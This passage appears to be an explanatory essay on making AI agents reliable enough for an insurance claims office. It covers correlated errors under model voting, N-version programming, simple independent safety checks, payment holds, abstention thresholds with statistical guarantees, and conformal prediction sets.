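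METR has since added longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If this is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is about 35 minutes with a constant hazard and 2 minutes with k = 0.6.

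METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To do so, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 50% horizons depend on assumptions about how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in those times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but barely change how fast they double.

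The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. This makes it risky to extrapolate down to the short tasks on which an agent might be 99% reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability more directly. Besides repeating each task, they reworded the instructions and made tools fail 20% of the time. Most models handled the tool failures well, but many still gave different results when a request was reworded. Across about two years of releases up to mid-2026, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline desk tasks and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The researchers argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the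 rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

Performance on ordinary work may be lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Before the claims office lets an agent reconcile hospital accounts, it should therefore test the agent on accounts its own examiners have already reconciled.

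## Can redundant checks make an unreliable model reliable?

The claims office's error budget allows 20 wrong decisions a day, and its model makes 200. One possible fix is to run three models on every claim and follow the majority. If each model is wrong on 2% of claims, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3p² − 2p³ = 3 × 0.02² − 2 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

The office would make about 12 wrong decisions a day, well within its error budget. The formula assumes that two wrong models agree, which is always true if the only question is whether to pay. If the question is how much to pay, they may give different amounts. Then there is no majority, and the office at least knows there has been an error.

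### Errors with a shared cause

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as an ambiguous line on the form. Each model has a 0.2% chance of failing together with the others and a 1.8% chance of failing by itself. The chance of a wrong majority is roughly

0.2% + (3 × 0.018² − 2 × 0.018³) ≈ 0.2% + 0.1% = 0.3%

That makes about 30 wrong decisions a day, 20 of them from the shared cause. Extra models would reduce the other 10, but the 20 would remain and use up the entire budget.

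Engineers call this calculation the *beta-factor model*. It describes *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail together for a shared reason. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that affect every copy at once, here 10%. When errors are rare, beta roughly equals the correlation between two components' errors. The model is crude, since a real cause may affect two copies but not the third, but it shows why a system can fail even if it meets the requirement that no single component failure may disable it.

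*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how much the benefit of redundancy depends on failures being independent. It considers three programs that run once a second and vote, each failing once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance of a wrong majority within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

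### Programs written by different people

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and the finished programs vote. The hope is that different people make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two American universities who were told not to discuss the work. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

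Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Each got a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

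Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of those angles.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped devise N-version programming, and some of his former students blamed the faults on a casual classroom process with too little testing. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of them. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

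In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, whose results were also inconsistent with independent failures. The reply is convincing on this narrow point because the critics had no data showing that failures were independent.

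Voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, while the average trio of voting programs failed on 4 in 100,000, a rate about 18 times lower. Based on their published failure counts, the trio's rate would have been about 1 in a million if the programs had failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 of 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. The main source of these shared failures was a question about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle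 that passes through all three points. When the points are nearly in line, this circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average trio. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419, so voting was very effective at removing failures unique to one program but much less effective at removing shared ones.

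Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting among five programs across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent failures.

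### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

The office's models would vote on answers instead of running programs, but the same problem arises. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

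*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge which of two responses is better, supports the same conclusion. It reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies on one benchmark. If the claims models' errors were that correlated, the beta-factor calculation would give about 88 wrong decisions a day, less than half of the original 200 but more than four times the budget.

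More voters don't help much once errors are correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and adding more votes can't raise that above 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

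A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to tell which one.

Choosing among several models' answers cannot produce a correct one when they are all wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about 2%, so a designer who measures only these will probably underestimate how often all the models fail together.

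### Choosing a second model

The office could instead use two models and send any disagreement to a person. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both err on a yes-or-no question, for error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two frontier models each err on 2% of claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong on about 86 claims a day. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and weaker open ones. At that correlation, if the office's second model is a weak one that errs on 10% of claims, both are wrong on only 49 claims a day, even though the checker makes five times as many mistakes. However, the two models disagree on about 1,100 claims a day instead of about 230, and somebody has to look at them.

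Adding a second model from a different company may do little to improve reliability. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect whether a model treated a claim as true, based on its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The results also depended on each model's accuracy, which varied a lot between pairs.

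The same researchers describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The office could ask each model separately whether "the policy covers this treatment" and whether "the policy excludes this treatment." If both models accept both statements, each must have made an error. The method gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that consistently get the answer backwards from two that are right.

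### A million steps without an error

Voting has also worked very well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

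MAKER asks for one move at a time, each in a fresh request, and keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose p is 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of about a million correct moves in a row is roughly 1 in 10^456. With k = 3, the error rate per move falls to one in a billion, and the whole solution succeeds 99.9% of the time. Longer tasks need a larger k, but k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

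The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the model only had to carry it out. Each request needed only that strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. Each move had one right answer that a program could match exactly, and the model was much more likely to give this answer than any wrong one. Errors also seemed nearly independent between attempts. When the researchers ran 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times.

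MAKER achieves some of that independence between errors by discarding any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Error rates jumped to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens (pieces of words). Discarding suspect answers barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even with this filter, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

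Much of the claims office's work lacks these features. Suppose a smudged \$7,000 looks like \$1,000, and the model reads it as \$1,000 in 80% of attempts. Voting under MAKER's rule would raise the chance of that error from 80% to 98.5%. Hard mathematics seems to have the same problem. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that one model's attempts share systematic mistakes, and that assigning them different strategies did not solve this. Voting could still help with the office's routine steps, such as copying a legible policy number.

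### A complex model and a simple check

A designer can pair a complex system with a very simple one instead of running several similar models. Littlewood and Rushby developed an argument for this design, and Burns and Littlewood explain and extend it in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. Channel A does the whole job and sometimes fails. Channel B does only the safety-critical part and is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same case.

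The events "A fails" and "B fails" are probably dependent, because a case that is hard for one may be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby replace the second event with "B is imperfect." Whether B contains a fault is settled before any case arrives, and a failure of A on today's case doesn't change it. Given the true probabilities, the two events are therefore independent. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

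chance that both fail ≤ chance that A fails × chance that B is imperfect

Suppose the claims model approves a payment above the policy's limit on 1 claim in 1,000. A short program blocks such payments, and engineers who have analysed it fully put the chance that it contains any fault at 1%. The average is then at most 1 bad payment in 100,000 claims, or one every ten days at 10,000 claims a day. This average combines a 99% chance that the program blocks every bad payment with a 1% chance that it lets through up to ten a day.

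For the bound to hold, B must be able to prevent the harm whatever A does. Here, the program therefore needs its own source for the policy limit and the power to stop the payment. The specification must also be right, as with a proof checker. And B must be simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect, so it can't be a second language model.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, and estimates of them can be dependent even though the events are not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood the rules. If they did, A fails on 1% of cases and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect; if they didn't, both are flawless. Averaged over the two possibilities, the estimates are 0.1% for A and 1% for B, and multiplying them gives 1 in 100,000. But the correct bound is 10% × 1% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000. Burns and Littlewood argue that the estimates can also be independent when the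 only question is whether a control system meets its deadlines, because engineers check the two channels' timing by very different methods.

### Limits on outputs and reversible actions

The payment check is a rule-based limit on outputs. Such rules cover only what somebody can state exactly, and they need reliable inputs. If the payment check takes the amount from the model, it won't catch the error from the smudged bill, since \$1,000 is an acceptable payment. It would need the amount from another source, such as the hospital's electronic record.

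When a limit blocks an output, the system also needs a safe action to take instead. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Sweden in which two programs control the signals, and any disagreement turns the lights red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnects the control of the flaps and slats, because the crew can land safely without it. The equivalent for the office is to hold a payment.

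Holding payments also makes mistakes easier to reverse. Suppose the office waits two days before it pays any large bill and meanwhile compares the amount with the hospital's record. If this catches nine of the ten large bills that the model misreads each day, only one wrong decision a day leaves the office, which is the manager's limit for such errors, even though the model still misreads ten. The same approach suits agents that change files or databases, since a deletion that takes effect after a week gives people time to cancel it. But a two-day hold on a request for urgent treatment could easily do more harm than the errors it prevents.

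## When should a model decline to answer?

A hold gives the office time to catch a mistake after the model has decided a claim. The office can also have the model *abstain* on some claims and leave them for somebody else to decide, which researchers call *selective prediction*.

### The cost of abstaining

Suppose the model's decision on a claim has probability p of being wrong. Answering has an expected cost of p times the cost of an error. Abstaining has a cost of its own, such as an examiner's time. The office should therefore abstain when

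p > cost of abstaining / cost of an error

This is *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition in 1970. The claims model saves \$40,000 a day in examiners' time on 10,000 claims, so each abstention costs \$4. An average error costs \$200, so the model should abstain when p is above 4/200, or 2%. If examiners get 1% of the withheld claims wrong, each abstention costs another \$2 and the threshold rises to 3%.

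A single threshold for every claim wastes money because some errors cost far more than others. After allowing for the chance of correction, a slightly wrong payment costs \$8, a wrongful denial \$420 and a misread large bill \$2,200. The model should therefore answer despite up to a 50% chance of a slightly wrong payment, but only up to about a 1% chance of a wrongful denial or a 0.2% chance of a misread large bill.

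### Answer rate and selective risk

Nobody knows the true p for a given claim. In practice, the office ranks claims by a confidence score and lets the model answer those above a threshold. The *answer rate* is the share of claims the model answers, and the *selective risk* is the error rate among them. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener formalized the trade-off between the two in 2010. With illustrative numbers, the office's model might perform like this:

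| Answer rate | Claims answered a day | Selective risk | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 0.28% | 20 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 0.2% | 12 |

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against the answer rate. The risk rises slowly at first, then steeply as the answer rate nears 100%. The curve's shape depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores carried no information, the curve would be flat at 2%, and the model would still make 140 errors a day at a 70% answer rate.

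Chow's rule applies to the error rate on each additional claim the model decides rather than the average over all its claims. When the answer rate goes from 70% to 80%, the model decides 1,000 more claims and makes about 20 more errors, an error rate of 2% on the added claims. Those errors cost about \$4,000, the same as having examiners decide the claims, so the office breaks even. Going from 80% to 100% adds 160 errors on 2,000 claims, an error rate of 8%, which is well above the limit set by Chow's rule.

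At a 70% answer rate, the model releases about 20 wrong decisions a day. This uses the manager's entire error budget and leaves no room for examiners' mistakes on the other 3,000 claims.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train models directly to reduce this area and report a better trade-off than methods that train for correctness or calibration. But the area averages over every answer rate from 0 to 100%, and the office will operate at only one.

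### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The office must estimate these rates from a calibration set, and if it tries many thresholds on the same claims, one may look safe by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv published a procedure in 2017 that corrects for this. For example, the office might have 20,000 labelled claims and accept a 5% risk of choosing a threshold that exceeds the budget.

1. The office fixes its candidate thresholds before it looks at any errors. It picks four, which let the model answer 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of claims.
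2. For each threshold, it counts the calibration claims that score above it, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. It computes an upper bound on the true selective risk. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate at which the chance of finding k or fewer errors among n claims would be only δ. For a single threshold, δ would be 5%. With four, the risks of a wrong bound could add up to 20%, so the office uses 5%/4 = 1.25% for each.
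4. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, it keeps the one that answers the most claims.

The limit here is 20 errors divided by the number of claims the model answers in a day. If the calibration set reflects the true rates, the results are:

| Answer rate | Claims above threshold | Errors found | Upper bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12,000 | 24 | 0.31% | 0.33% |
| 70% | 14,000 | 39 | 0.40% | 0.29% |
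| 80% | 16,000 | 80 | 0.64% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 20,000 | 400 | 2.23% | 0.20% |

Only the 60% threshold passes, so the guarantee requires 1,000 extra abstentions a day. Labelling more claims would do little to help certify the 70% threshold, because its true selective risk of 0.28% is so close to the limit of 0.286% that telling them apart would take about four million accepted claims. With only 2,000 labelled claims, the office couldn't certify any of the four thresholds. About 1,200 claims would score above the 60% threshold, and the bound would be 0.36% even if the model got them all right.

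The office can avoid dividing the 5% if it tests the thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stops at the first failure. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this kind. This order of testing would lower the office's bound at 60% from 0.31% to 0.28%, but the 70% threshold would still fail. With a limit of 15% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, *COIN* kept 85% of the right answers from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, compared with 49% for an earlier method.

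That limit was not demanding, since the same model gets only about 17% of CommonsenseQA wrong when it answers everything. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026), the source of this figure, tests a similar procedure on seven open models. With a 5% limit on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B answered 62% of the questions and got 4.0% of those wrong, compared with 8.8% when it answered all of them. For Vicuna-7B, which gets 17% of the questions wrong, the procedure found no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 trials. Even the 5% limit is 15 times as high as the office's.

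Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with the divided δ but use the undivided one in their experiments, citing fixed-order testing. But their printed algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure, so the argument for fixed-order testing doesn't strictly apply. They also counted a free-form answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so the threshold can control only the errors that this grading detects.

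The 95% confidence refers to the draw of the calibration set. Up to one office in 20 that followed the procedure would choose a threshold that exceeds its limit, and it would have no warning. The guarantee also assumes that new claims are exchangeable with the calibration claims, and it applies to accepted claims on average, not to any one of them. (Conformal sets, which offer several candidate answers instead of withholding one, come with a different guarantee.)

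### Where the confidence score comes from

The procedure is valid for any score, but a less informative score leads to more abstentions. For a language model, the signal that takes the least compute is *token probability*, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. *Stated confidence* is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is. In *self-checking*, the model receives its own answer and classifies it as true or false, and the probability of "True" becomes the score. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right.

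The office could also have the model answer several times and measure *agreement among samples*. A common measure, *semantic entropy*, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is zero if all ten readings of a bill agree, and 0.61 if seven give \$1,000 and three give \$7,000.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers tends to be a better signal for when to decline than token probability. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared signals on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 85% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy, which measures this agreement, were wrong, compared with 59% for token probability. Semantic entropy requires several answers to every question. A probe needs only one,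 but someone has to label a set of answers to train it.

Stated confidence is attractive mainly because a company can get it from a model whose internals it can't see. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *I-CALM* on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of them and got 53% of its answers wrong. When the researchers kept only the answers with the highest stated confidence, 56% of the total, the error rate fell to 32%. At an answer rate of 45%, Llama-3-8B's error rate was 57% with stated confidence and 61% with token probability. All of these error rates are far too high for an office that wants 0.33%.

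Whether self-checking helps depends heavily on the task. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tried it with five small open models on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge has hard science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The error rates below are for Qwen2.5-7B when it answered the half of the questions with the highest scores:

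| Confidence score | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 36.2% | 39.2% |
| Self-check | 12.1% | 35.1% |
| Total token probability | 14.8% | 25.7% |

Self-checking cut the error rate on ARC-Challenge by two-thirds but barely helped on TruthfulQA. Adding up the token probabilities instead of averaging them did nearly as well on ARC-Challenge and much better on TruthfulQA, without a second request to the model. (The total sometimes selects a different answer from the average, so this row reflects better answers as well as better scores.)

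A plausible explanation is that a model can catch a slip in reasoning when it checks its answer, but will repeat a misconception it has learned. Phalod suggests a similar explanation but cautions that the two tests differ in many ways. Self-checking was harmful for some models. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B scored a right answer above a wrong one in only 36% of pairs, worse than the 50% expected from random scores.

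In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme found that letting models reason for longer made them more accurate and also more confident in their correct answers. But much of that extra computation goes into answers that turn out wrong. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore apply a rule related to Chow's while the model is still reasoning. A probe repeatedly estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and the model stops and abstains once this chance falls below the value of abstaining. On hard competition mathematics, the small model Phi-3 normally gets 16% of problems right. When it abstained on 90% of them with this method, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for other ways of deciding when to abstain.

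### Training a model to decline

Instead of using the threshold, a company could just tell the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. This approach has some basis, since *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal confidence signals affect whether a model answers or abstains. But the instruction's effect is hard to predict. When Zong and colleagues tried it on PopQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

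Developers can also train a model to abstain. One method, TruthRL, rewards a model with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a semantic entropy threshold on the original models, adjusting the threshold until both approaches answered the same share of questions. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the trained models got 26.9% of their answers wrong on average, compared with 31.3% for the original models with the threshold.

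The trained models turned out to be better at answering, not at abstaining. Zhang and colleagues show this by splitting selective risk into parts:

selective risk = r/c − G − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r is the original model's error rate without abstention, c is the answer rate, and D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have gotten wrong. G is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. For the claims office at a 70% answer rate, r is 2%, G is zero, and D is 180 out of 3,000, or 6%. These values give the table's 0.28%, apart from rounding. In the experiment, D was 84% for the trained models and 85% for semantic entropy, so the trained models' advantage came from G, which averaged about 5 percentage points.

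This suggests training a model only to answer correctly and leaving abstention to a threshold. With a probe providing the score, that approach reduced the average error rate to 26.0%. Zhang and colleagues compared it with versions of TruthRL trained with higher or lower rewards for abstention, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The lead is small, but a threshold also lets the office change the answer rate at any time. Retraining with a different reward for abstention changed TruthRL's answer rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations.

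Training still has a practical advantage when generating an answer takes a lot of computation. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide before starting a problem whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. On mathematics, a trained Qwen3-4B made this decision slightly better than a method that had to generate five complete answers and check how often they agreed. Reinforcement learning preserved the model's ability to solve problems, but training it only to reproduce the correct decisions left it with 13% of its original performance.

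### Why tests reward guessing

Developers have had little incentive to make models abstain, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for it, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a false statement.

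Their proposal is to print a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. This is Chow's rule written as a test score. The claims office should abstain when the chance of error is above 2%, so its target is 98% and its penalty is 49 points. In money, a right decision saves \$4, and a wrong one costs \$200 minus the \$4 saved, or 49 times as much.

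The penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks best. Without a penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would beat Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 points to about 59 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. The test's net score subtracts one point per wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 50%. On that score, Gemini leads by 54 to 46. With a 9-point penalty, the same answers would give Gemini about 14 points and Claude about −130. Both models might have abstained more if the instructions had announced that penalty.

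Announcing a penalty may not be enough, though. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and gain 0.4 for abstaining. It got about 42% of its answers wrong. They then raised the penalty to 100 points, so that answering made sense only above 99.4% confidence, and the error rate stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points reduced the error rate only to about 29%. An office that needs a particular error rate should therefore enforce it with a threshold outside the model. Better test scoring could still encourage developers to build models with more useful confidence scores.

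### Confident errors

A threshold removes only the errors that receive low confidence scores. If a smudge makes \$7,000 look like \$1,000 and all ten samples give \$1,000, semantic entropy is zero and the claim passes even the strictest threshold.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test for such failures that uses questions about a written passage, some with the right passage and others with a replacement that doesn't support any answer. A method based on several fine-tuned versions of a model answered only 3.6% to 7.6% of the questions with a replaced passage, while semantic entropy still answered most of them. No threshold lowered semantic entropy's answer rate to that of the first method, probably because many sets of samples agreed completely, which gives an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

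With the original passages, however, semantic entropy had the lower selective risk at most answer rates, so a company that tested only on those passages would have preferred it. The claims office can run a similar test by attaching the wrong medical records to some old claims and counting how many of those claims the model still decides.

### Uneven abstention

A model can also abstain much more often for one group of people than for others. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 daily claims come from small clinics that fill in forms by hand, and the model gives these claims low scores. At an overall answer rate of 70%, it might answer 6,900 of the 9,000 typed claims but only 100 of the 1,000 handwritten ones. If claims the model doesn't answer take two weeks longer, 90% of the small clinics' patients wait the extra two weeks, compared with 23% of everyone else.

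The handwritten claims that the model does answer may also be less accurate. If 6 of the 20 daily errors are among them, their selective risk is 6%, compared with 0.2% for typed claims, even though the overall risk is within the limit. The certified threshold doesn't prevent this because it controls only the average.

One response is to certify a separate threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops guarantees for this, but they require enough labelled cases from every group. To show with 95% confidence that handwritten claims meet the 0.33% limit, the office would need about 900 accepted handwritten claims with no errors. A stricter threshold would also make the model abstain on even more handwritten claims, so those patients would get more accurate decisions but wait longer. To improve both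 accuracy and waiting time, the office would have to make the forms easier to read, for example by giving the clinics an electronic version.

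## What does a conformal guarantee promise?

A threshold lets the model either answer or decline to answer. *Conformal prediction* instead lets it give several answers and guarantees how often the right one is among them.

Suppose the claims model classifies each claim by giving a probability to each of 30 treatment categories. The conformal set might be just {knee surgery} for a legible claim and {knee surgery, hip surgery, physiotherapy} for a smudged one, which leaves an examiner only three categories to choose from. The manager wants the set to contain the right category for 99% of claims, which is a *miss rate* of 1%.

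### Building the sets

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the usual version, *split conformal prediction*. With a calibration set of 999 claims, it works like this:

1. For each calibration claim, the office computes a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right category. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
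2. It sorts the 999 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (999 + 1) × 99% = 990 as its threshold.
3. For a new claim, it includes every category whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.97, the set contains every category to which the model gives a probability of at least 3%.

The proof works by ranking the scores. The new claim's score is unknown because its right category isn't known yet. But if the claims are exchangeable, that score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 scores. The set misses the right category only if the new score is above the 990th smallest calibration score, which puts it in one of the top ten places. The chance of that is 10/1,000, or 1%.

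For n calibration cases and a target miss rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If no two scores are tied, then

1 − α ≤ average coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

For the office, these limits are 99% and 99.1%. The upper limit allows for rounding, but 990 is a whole number, so the average coverage is exactly 99%.

The proof doesn't assume that the model is any good. If its scores were random noise, the sets would still have 99% coverage, but they would contain about 29.7 of the 30 categories on average. Better scores make the sets smaller.

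The size of the calibration set limits how low a miss rate the office can usefully request. For any rate below 1/(n + 1), here 0.1%, step 2 requires the 1,000th smallest of 999 scores, which does not exist. The method then sets the threshold to infinity, so every set contains all 30 categories.

### An average or a high probability?

The 1% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn, so the rate for the one set it has may be higher or lower. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that if the claims are independent draws from one distribution and no scores are tied, the coverage for a given calibration set follows a beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For the office, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. In 95 of 100 calibration sets, the true miss rate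 would be between about 0.5% and 1.7%, or 50 to 170 misses a day.

The manager may prefer to be 95% confident that her own office's miss rate is at most 1%. She can get this by using the 995th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 990th. The average miss rate falls to 0.5%, and the sets get larger.

Suppose 100 insurers each collect 999 labelled claims and aim for a 1% miss rate. If they all use the 990th score, their miss rates average 1%, but about 46 of them have a higher rate without knowing it. If they all use the 995th, only about three do. Exchangeability is enough to guarantee the average, but the high-probability guarantee needs the stronger assumption of independent draws.

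### Other kinds of loss

A miss is all or nothing, which suits some tasks badly. If a hospital bill lists eight treatments and the model finds seven, the office may want to count an eighth of an error. *Conformal risk control* extends the average guarantee to any loss that has a maximum and never increases as the set grows. With B for the largest possible loss, the office picks the smallest sets for which

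(total loss on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B allows for the largest possible loss on the new case. With 999 bills, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 1%, the total calibration loss can be at most 9. The total would reach 9 if, for example, the model missed a quarter of the treatments on each of 36 bills and none on the rest.

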